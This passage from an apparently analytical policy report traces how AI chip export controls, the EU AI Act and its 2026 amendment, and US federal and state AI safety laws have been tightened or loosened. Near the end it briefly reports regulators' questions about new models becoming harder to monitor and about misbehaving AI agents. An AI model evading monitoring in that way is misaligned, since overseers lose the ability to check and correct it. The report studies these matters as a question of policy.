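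These chips exchanged data more slowly, so they performed worse when thousands of them had to work together on one training run. Engineers could work around part of this slowdown. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also limited a chip's processing power per square millimetre, so that companies could not sell many small, efficient chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then built the H20, whose rating of 2,368 was below the 2,400 at which a lighter set of requirements began.

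By that measure the H20 had about 15% of the H100's power, but its memory was faster, at 4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35. Memory speed matters a lot when a finished model answers questions, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for every few characters it produces. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H20 could read them about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. The H20, sold as a weaker substitute for the restricted H100, could therefore be faster for a single user. Processing power matters more when a chip serves many users at once.

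Redesign loosens a rule without amending it, as drift can, but it is deliberate and much faster. BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and more than a year to restrict the H20, and Nvidia could legally sell both in the meantime. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in mid-2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s that year, worth about $12 billion. BIS seems to have learned from this, since the January 2026 rule limits memory speed as well as processing power.

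An export limit can still be useful when companies design chips that fall just within it. Nvidia sold China the H20 because it could not sell the H100, and the H20 was much worse for training large models. But because companies can redesign their chips, the best chip listed in a control is not a reliable guide to the control's strength.

### Moving either way in weeks

A 2018 law exempts export controls from the usual requirements to publish a draft, take comments and wait before a rule takes effect. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day BIS published it, 38 days after President Trump announced he would allow H200 sales. The remote-access rule also took effect on publication, and its comment period runs until January 2027.

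BIS can act even faster by writing to a single company, as it did in April 2025 when a letter stopped H20 sales. Loosening can take even less, because officials can change the policy by starting to approve licences, without publishing anything. The government gave up its H20 restriction about three months after imposing it.

The procedure therefore favours neither loosening nor tightening. The president can block either, and what matters is who has the president's attention. The remote-access rule shows how informal this can be. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the bureau's own rule. In Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called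 this unheard of.

Trade talks led the United States both to tighten and to loosen the controls. In May 2025, while China was limiting exports of the rare earths used in magnets and electronics, the United States required licences for exports of chip-design software to China. It lifted the requirement about five weeks later, after the two governments agreed on terms for restoring rare-earth supplies. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the return of H20 sales was part of the same deal. When a government adopts a control partly as leverage, it intends to trade the control away, so the reversal is weak evidence that officials changed their minds about the danger.

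Lobbying mostly pushed towards looser controls, as it had in the 1990s. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to strip the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that he had given $25 million towards President Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at the president's Florida club. The payments don't prove that he bought a decision, and the H20 restriction came within days of a visit to that club. The administration also acquired a financial interest in chip sales, asking for 15%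 of the revenue from H20 sales to China and later 25% from the H200.

Nvidia also had a policy argument, which Lutnick adopted. It argued that Chinese developers who build on American chips depend on American software and suppliers, which gives the United States some influence over them that it would lose under a total ban.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Evasion helped end the encryption controls by showing that they no longer worked, but evasion of the AI chip controls has mostly led to demands for stricter ones. This is probably because better enforcement has some chance of working on advanced chips, which come from a handful of factories and have to be carried across a border, whereas anyone can copy a program for free.

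The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the company's chips were reaching China inside smuggled computers, but said Nvidia had not knowingly diverted any. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after Megaspeed impeded some of Nvidia's inspections. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

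Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them and, for most of this period, was widely treated as legal. A Chinese developer could send its data to a data centre in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, train a model there on chips it could not import, and download the result. BIS asked for public comment on the problem in October 2023 but took three more years to produce a rule. By then the Commerce Department was under heavy criticism, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

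The rule requires a licence when a seller knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, so the limit will cover smaller clusters as chips improve. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American customers.

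BIS counts linked data centres together towards the limit, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. If a company can stay under the limit by dividing its customers among unconnected buildings, engineers may next redesign data centres to fit the rule. In the rule, BIS also makes assertions about whether earlier rentals were lawful, which the firm calls "significant but contestable".

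### The annual defence bill

Congress may soon take some of this discretion away from the president. It passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might not pass alone. In July 2026 they moved to add three measures on chips, and China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

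Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that Scott's approval was the last one needed to include them in the defense bill, and that negotiators might release the agreed text within days. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill and the president had to sign it, so none of the three measures was law yet.

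The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators have already softened the bill, which would now require American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of banning such servicing outright.

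Under a statute, the president could no longer allow Blackwell sales by letter but could still tighten the controls on his own authority. The law would deliberately make loosening harder than tightening, much as the 1997 waiting period did, but only for as long as the ban lasted. The 30-day window may be weaker than it looks. It resembles the procedure for arms sales, under which Congress has never stopped a sale with a resolution of disapproval. Congress passed several in 2019, but President Trump vetoed them.

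### Undoing a rule and undoing its effects

A government can quickly restore a ban on chip sales, but the ban doesn't remove chips that buyers already have. DeepSeek was still training on H800s a year after BIS had banned their sale. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that included the April 2025 restriction, all made before the restriction applied. Buyers who expect a restriction also have a reason to order early, so they can acquire more chips while rules are loose than the length of that period suggests.

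Recovering hardware is possible in principle. In 1997 China returned a Sun Microsystems computer that had ended up at a military institute in Changsha, but that was a single machine, and American officials knew where it was. Location tracking would help to find diverted chips, but recovering a chip from a foreign data centre would take much more than knowing where it is.

Chips that have already been delivered lose value over time. If a seller delivers 300,000 chips before a ban returns, and progress and breakdowns cut their value by 30% a year relative to new chips, then after three years they are worth about as much as 100,000 new ones. Hardware delivered by mistake therefore gives the buyer a large but shrinking advantage, though a model trained on it or a discovery made with it lasts longer.

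Rented computing is easier to take back than chips that have been sold. The November 2026 BIS rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit 90 days to obtain a licence. If the government refuses, the customer loses access to the chips but keeps any model it has trained. A government that is unsure how strict to be therefore has a reason to allow rentals before sales. US policy has come close to the opposite, since the rule restricted remote access to chips while BIS still allowed H200 sales to China case by case.

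Strict rules can also have effects after they are lifted. To satisfy the encryption controls, programmers built deliberately weak "export-grade" modes into web browsers and servers. The government lifted the limits in 2000, which made these modes unnecessary, but many websites and browsers still supported them fifteen years later. Researchers found that attackers could trick those sites and browsers into using the weak modes and then break the keys.

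The most serious argument of this kind is that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market, and with it the revenue and practice they need to catch up. Those chipmakers would remain even if the United States later lifted the ban. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He called the controls a failure, though Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake.

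Events after the H20 reversal partly support him. The US government allowed sales again, but that didn't bring back the customers. Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. According to Faisal, Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter.

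Something similar happened with American satellites. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list after a scandal over American companies' help to Chinese rocket engineers. European manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts that needed a licence. Congress did not let the president move satellites back until 2013, and the European suppliers were still in the market. The satellite rule took far longer to reverse than any of the chip rules because it was in a statute.

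It's much harder to say how much of China's progress in chips the controls caused. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a formal goal in 2015, years before the first AI chip rule. It later refused the H20, but a government already set on self-sufficiency might eventually have turned away American chips whatever the US did. Nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown if Nvidia had been free to compete. The controls have also held Chinese manufacturers back by denying them advanced chipmaking machines. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

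A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chip factories customers they may keep after the ban ends, while a ban on chipmaking machines limits what those factories can make. The defence bill would tighten both bans. If Congress instead loosened the chip ban and kept the machine ban, Chinese companies could buy more American chips and would have less reason to wait for domestic ones.

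## The EU AI Act

The European Union loosened part of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, within two years of the Act's entry into force and only days before most of that part was due to apply. The Act should have been hard to loosen, because any change needs a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. A US president, by contrast, can change most export controls alone.

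### What the Act requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates others according to their risk. An AI system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it.

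The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a separate chapter. Their developers must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

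The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages. The bans applied from February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk products a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

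### Passing the Act

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Parliament followed in June 2023 with a text that put duties on the developers of such models. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments objected, preferring codes of conduct to binding rules, but negotiators agreed the next month to keep the chapter. So the Act became stricter during its passage, because a new technology had appeared that the first draft did not cover.

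Parliament gave its final approval in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### The amendment of 2026

In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk rules and simplify others. It was part of a larger package that would also change the EU's data protection law.

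FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* described how the proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards, with final dates by which the rules would apply even if the standards weren't ready. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and adopted the final dates. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed much more than the timetable.

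| Subject | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Duties apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Looser |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | Duties apply from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Looser |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Required from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Looser |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it, and need not guarantee any level | Looser |
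| Safety components | Broad definition | Excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety | Looser |
| Machinery | Covered by the Act's high-risk duties | Covered by machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching duties by 2 August 2028 | Unclear |
| Sexual images of real people made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Tighter |
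| The Commission's AI Office | Narrower role in supervising AI systems | Sole supervisor of most systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect and fine | Tighter |

The new bans apply to a company that sells an AI system meant for making such images, or one that can foreseeably make them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The AI Office can now impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order.

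Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendment did not change the eight existing bans, the duties for general-purpose models or most of the transparency rules. It did loosen the literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025, so the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is not quite right that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

People who wanted a lighter law were disappointed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The core duties for these systems survived almost intact, and companies will have to meet them later unless the EU amends the Act again.

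Some of the loosening will outlast the delay, however. The high-risk duties do not cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose a company starts selling a program for screening job applicants in November 2027. Under the original date, the program would have had to comply from its first sale, but under the new one, the company can keep selling it after December 2027 without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. One unit sold before the duties apply exempts every later unit of the same type and model. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) Most software changes often, so many of these exemptions may not last long. But the rule gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid redesigning them, even to make them safer.

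### Thirty-eight months and eight months

The amendment passed about five times as fast as the Act. Its dates come partly from itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Step | AI Act | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
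| Deal between Parliament and Council | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's final approval | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| Time from proposal to signature | Almost 38 months | Less than 8 months |

The two tasks were too different in size for this to be strong evidence that loosening is easier. The Act created a new system of regulation in 113 articles, while the most important part of the amendment replaced a few dates. The amendment also had a deadline, while nothing comparable applied to the original Act. Parliament and the Council finished the amendment six days before 2 August 2026, when the duties for high-risk uses would otherwise have applied automatically.

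The delay is better compared with the new bans, because both were in the same bill. The bans took no longer to pass than the delay, and probably less time, since the Commission's proposal had not included them. Parliament and the Council added them after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, flooded X with sexualised images of real women around New Year 2026. The EU can therefore tighten its law quickly too, when the change is narrow, the public is angry and a suitable bill is already being negotiated.

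The delay had less support than the original Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), members approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Votes against rose by only 11 from 2024, but abstentions more than tripled.

### Why the EU delayed the rules

The EU's official reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. The Act requires a provider to make its system suitably accurate and robust, and a standard sets out specific tests and procedures for doing so. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply.

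The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023, before the Act's text was final. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, after the original start date had passed. The rest were still in development. Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

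The missing standards explain the new dates, but not why the EU softened the literacy duty or narrowed the definition of a safety component. On the literacy duty, the amending law refers to the burden on companies, especially small ones. That fits the second explanation, that European leaders had come to see regulation as a threat to the economy. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had strengthened that view, and Raposo points out that the amendment was discussed in terms of "simplification" and "burden reduction". In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, also links the changes to the debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. The Commission was proposing to simplify several other laws at the same time, which missing AI standards cannot explain.

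American pressure is the third explanation. Vice-President JD Vance warned European leaders against excessive regulation of AI in February 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. This pressure may have influenced the timing, but it does not explain well which rules the EU changed. The rules for general-purpose models burden American AI developers most. The EU did not change those duties, began enforcing them on schedule and gave the AI Office more power over products built on the same models. The high-risk rules it delayed also apply to European manufacturers, banks and software companies, which had been asking for relief. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, acknowledged American opposition to international AI rules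 and promised to keep pursuing them.

The first two explanations can both be true. The lack of standards made a delay easier to defend, including to supporters of the Act who had no interest in cutting regulation.

### Does an unready rule protect anyone?

More than a hundred civil-society groups, including digital rights organisations and trade unions, opposed the package from the start, describing it in November 2025 as a historic rollback of digital rights. FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* reports their warning that a delay would weaken AI governance during a pivotal period. If a biased program rejects someone for a job or a loan in early 2027, that person cannot rely on the Act's high-risk duties. Companies that prepared on time spent money that their slower competitors saved, which may teach both groups to wait for the next delay.

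Defenders of the delay respond that a duty protects no one if companies can't yet comply with it. This argument is strongest where the Act requires an outside body to certify a system, as it does for some biometric systems and many products. If no such body is ready, a company can't legally sell its system, however safe it is.

But the Act lets providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, including those for hiring and credit. Standards are voluntary, so a provider can try to meet the duties without them, though this costs more and a regulator is less certain to agree. Keeping records or assigning someone to oversee a system does not depend on a finished standard. The amending law refers to implementation difficulties and "a significant increase in implementation costs", which is a weaker claim than saying compliance was impossible. The EU could have brought in the simpler duties on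 time and delayed only those that needed outside certification or detailed standards.

The same argument may return in 2027. Under the new fixed dates, the duties will apply on 2 December 2027 even if most of the standards are still missing. A further delay will again require the Commission, Parliament and the Council to act in time, and this time the stricter rule will apply if any of them blocks it.

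### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms. A voluntary code contains the details. Independent experts drafted it over nine months for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

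The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a regulator inspect signatories' safety frameworks. A signatory must define levels of risk for its models, explain which it considers acceptable and keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art". It must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident gives it reason to think the framework is inadequate. Whenever it updates the framework, it must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the change.

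This should end the kind of silent revision that Zhu found, at least for the AI Office. The public is entitled to much less information, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

The AI Office can't block a change in advance, but signatories to the code have promised to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. That measure makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic therefore remains committed, under the code, to something close to the duty to pause that it removed from its own policy in February 2026.

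The weakness is that each company decides what is acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that the AI Office enforces definitions that come partly from developers, who don't have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing. Suppose a signatory decides to let its model give novices 20% more help with a dangerous task than it previously allowed. It would have to tell the AI Office and justify the new limit, but the code sets no numerical limit that the change would violate. The code also defines best practice as what developers accept as best at the time, so the standard could fall if they all loosened their frameworks together.

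One security provision can loosen without anyone amending it. Signatories do not have to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense because protecting the weaker model would achieve little, but it will cover more models as the best downloadable ones improve. The Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations has the opposite effect, because the rules apply to more models as more of them cross it. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. The Commission can do that without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

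The code is likewise easier to change than the Act, and the 2026 amendment kept it that way. In *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (July 2025), Covington expected the Commission to adopt the code formally through an implementing act, a type of binding decision. The amendment removed the Commission's power to do so, on the ground that such codes have limited legal effect.

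The code therefore makes loosening harder only if the AI Office is willing to reject a developer's reasons. It can do so since gaining the power, on 2 August 2026, to demand documents, test models itself, require corrections and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent those requests on 24 August.

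*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties if necessary, including removing models from the market. They also called on them to build the capacity to check what developers report about their computing power and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

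## United States AI rules: the 2023 executive order, Colorado and California

The EU needed three institutions to agree before it could postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. In the United States, one president ended the main federal rule for advanced AI models on his first day in office. Colorado replaced its AI law before the law had applied to anyone. California's governor vetoed a strict bill and signed a modest one a year later. The state is now considering proposals stricter than the vetoed bill.

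### An order that lasted fifteen months

In July 2023 seven AI companies made safety pledges at the White House. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* described the pledges as non-binding and noted that the administration was also preparing an executive order. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023.

The order made one kind of disclosure compulsory. A company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to report the training to the Commerce Department, along with how it protected the model's weights and what its safety tests had found. The threshold was well above the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* described the requirement as a duty to disclose large training runs. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from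 industry. The order did not require developers to make their models safer or wait for approval. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) called the order "quite light-touch".

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it, so the duty to report ended with the order. A final rule would have legally outlasted the order, since the new administration would have had to repeal it separately, though officials could have stopped enforcing it immediately.

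Revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. Three days later, Trump told officials to review that work and drop whatever conflicted with his policy, but much of it survived in altered form. The AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and continued testing. New instructions to federal agencies in April 2025 kept their chief AI officers and required minimum safeguards for the government's own high-impact uses of AI. Technical guidance on the risks of generative AI remained available. The government therefore kept much of its own work and its voluntary work with companies, but dropped the one requirement it had placed on developers.

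This history is weak evidence that AI rules are easier to loosen than to tighten. Creating the reporting duty and ending it each took only a president's signature, and a later president could restore it the same way.

### Colorado's law, replaced before it applied

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Companies that built or used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing, had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. They also had to assess their systems' effects, tell people when AI was involved and offer a way to appeal. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

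Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Technology companies and business groups lobbied for changes, and in May 2025 Polis and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, were among those who asked for a delay. At a special session that August, negotiators failed to agree on how to divide liability between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them, so the legislature only postponed the law's effective date to 30 June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump added federal pressure by singling out the Colorado law in an executive order against state AI rules.

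LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed the Act on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which requires compliance from 1 January 2027. The 2024 duties had been due to take effect in less than seven weeks and never applied. The new law still requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, but drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments.

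Colorado's change was a loosening, because the new law requires less of companies than the old text did and gives them eleven more months to comply. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its effects on people. That fairly describes the new law's purpose, and Colorado will still regulate such decisions more closely than most states. Anyone relying on a list of statutes could miss the loosening. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists the 2024 Act as due to apply in January 2027, as if the legislature had only postponed it again.

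Colorado and the EU each loosened a law between its passage and its start date, which may be when a law is most vulnerable. Opponents can already foresee what it will cost them. But few companies have spent enough on compliance to want the law kept so that rivals can't undercut them, and nobody has yet used it to challenge a refused loan, so the people it would help have no benefit from it to lose yet.

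### California's three attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers choose their own safeguards and the state checks what they say about them. Newsom signed SB 53, which follows that approach, in September 2025. The law has been in effect since January 2026.

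A year later Newsom reversed himself on part of SB 1047. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft stricter rules, including a version of the "kill switch" he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. On 7 December legislators introduced bills based on them, starting with AB 1, the ASSURE Act.

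| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | Proposals of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 calculations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Over 10^25 calculations, under AB 1 |
| Preventing disasters | Reasonable care | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Enforceable safety standards |
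| Outside checks | A yearly audit | None required | Independent evaluators working inside companies |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut its model down promptly | No duty | The state could order an emergency shutdown |
| Self-improving AI | No specific limit | No specific limit | A cap or a temporary moratorium |

SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects whistleblowers. The second row shows its largest omission. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a system already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The company must still keep any safeguard that its own framework promises. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the omission, arguing that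 nobody yet agrees on standards for dangerous behaviour, so the state should collect reports of real incidents before it writes technical rules.

California has also passed two laws on auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and that a court may consider an audit by one of them if someone later sues the developer. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register for AI auditors from 2029.

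The new proposals go beyond the vetoed bill, SB 1047. That bill would have left the decision to shut a model down largely to its developer, whereas the new proposals would let the state order a shutdown. They also add limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more capable successor without human help. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes a temporary moratorium on this practice.

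Another bill in the package, SB 27, would limit the share of its computing power that a developer may use for AI research, set a minimum for spending on safety, and delay the use of new models for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses it but says he would not have done so a year earlier, when he would have feared that the state might apply it badly or too aggressively. A limit set as a share could allow more research as a company adds chips, even if no one amends the law. If the limit were 20%, a company that went from one million chips to three million could use 600,000 for research instead of 200,000. SB 27 lets the government change its limits over time, which could correct this or make it worse.

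None of these bills is law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the legislation as soon as he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Moses notes that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, and that taking effect sooner generally requires a two-thirds vote, a budget measure or emergency powers. A bill passed by an ordinary majority in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

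### Did the modest law help or get in the way?

Campaigners often have to decide whether to accept a weak bill. It may lead to a stronger law, or it may satisfy legislators who would otherwise have passed something stricter. In June 2025, when no American law dealt specifically with catastrophic AI risks, Salib argued for accepting one. He said that people who rejected an imperfect bill in the hope of a better one would probably get a worse one or nothing.

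California's experience so far supports him. AB 1 amends SB 53, keeping the published frameworks and incident reports and adding evaluators, stronger enforcement and a lower size threshold. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that it would also cover more companies and more of the model development process. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, says it brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Because SB 53 was already law, AB 1's sponsors did not have to argue again over whether California should regulate these companies at all.

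According to Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 was also meant to produce evidence for later policy. This second purpose probably contributed less to the tightening. The state will not publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports until 2027, and much of what the public learned in 2026 about misbehaving AI agents came from developers' own disclosures and independent investigators such as METR.

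In New York, California's modest law, SB 53, had the opposite effect. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Salib describes that version as requiring developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and put in place "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the broader duty to prevent unreasonable risks and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a faster, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts with California's deadlines, which vary with the level of danger. The Act applies from 1 January 2027.

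So California's legislators had a law to strengthen in SB 53, which also gave New York's governor a reason to ask for weaker requirements. A weak law in one state evidently doesn't prevent a stricter one in another. Illinois went further than both California and New York in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires large developers to undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

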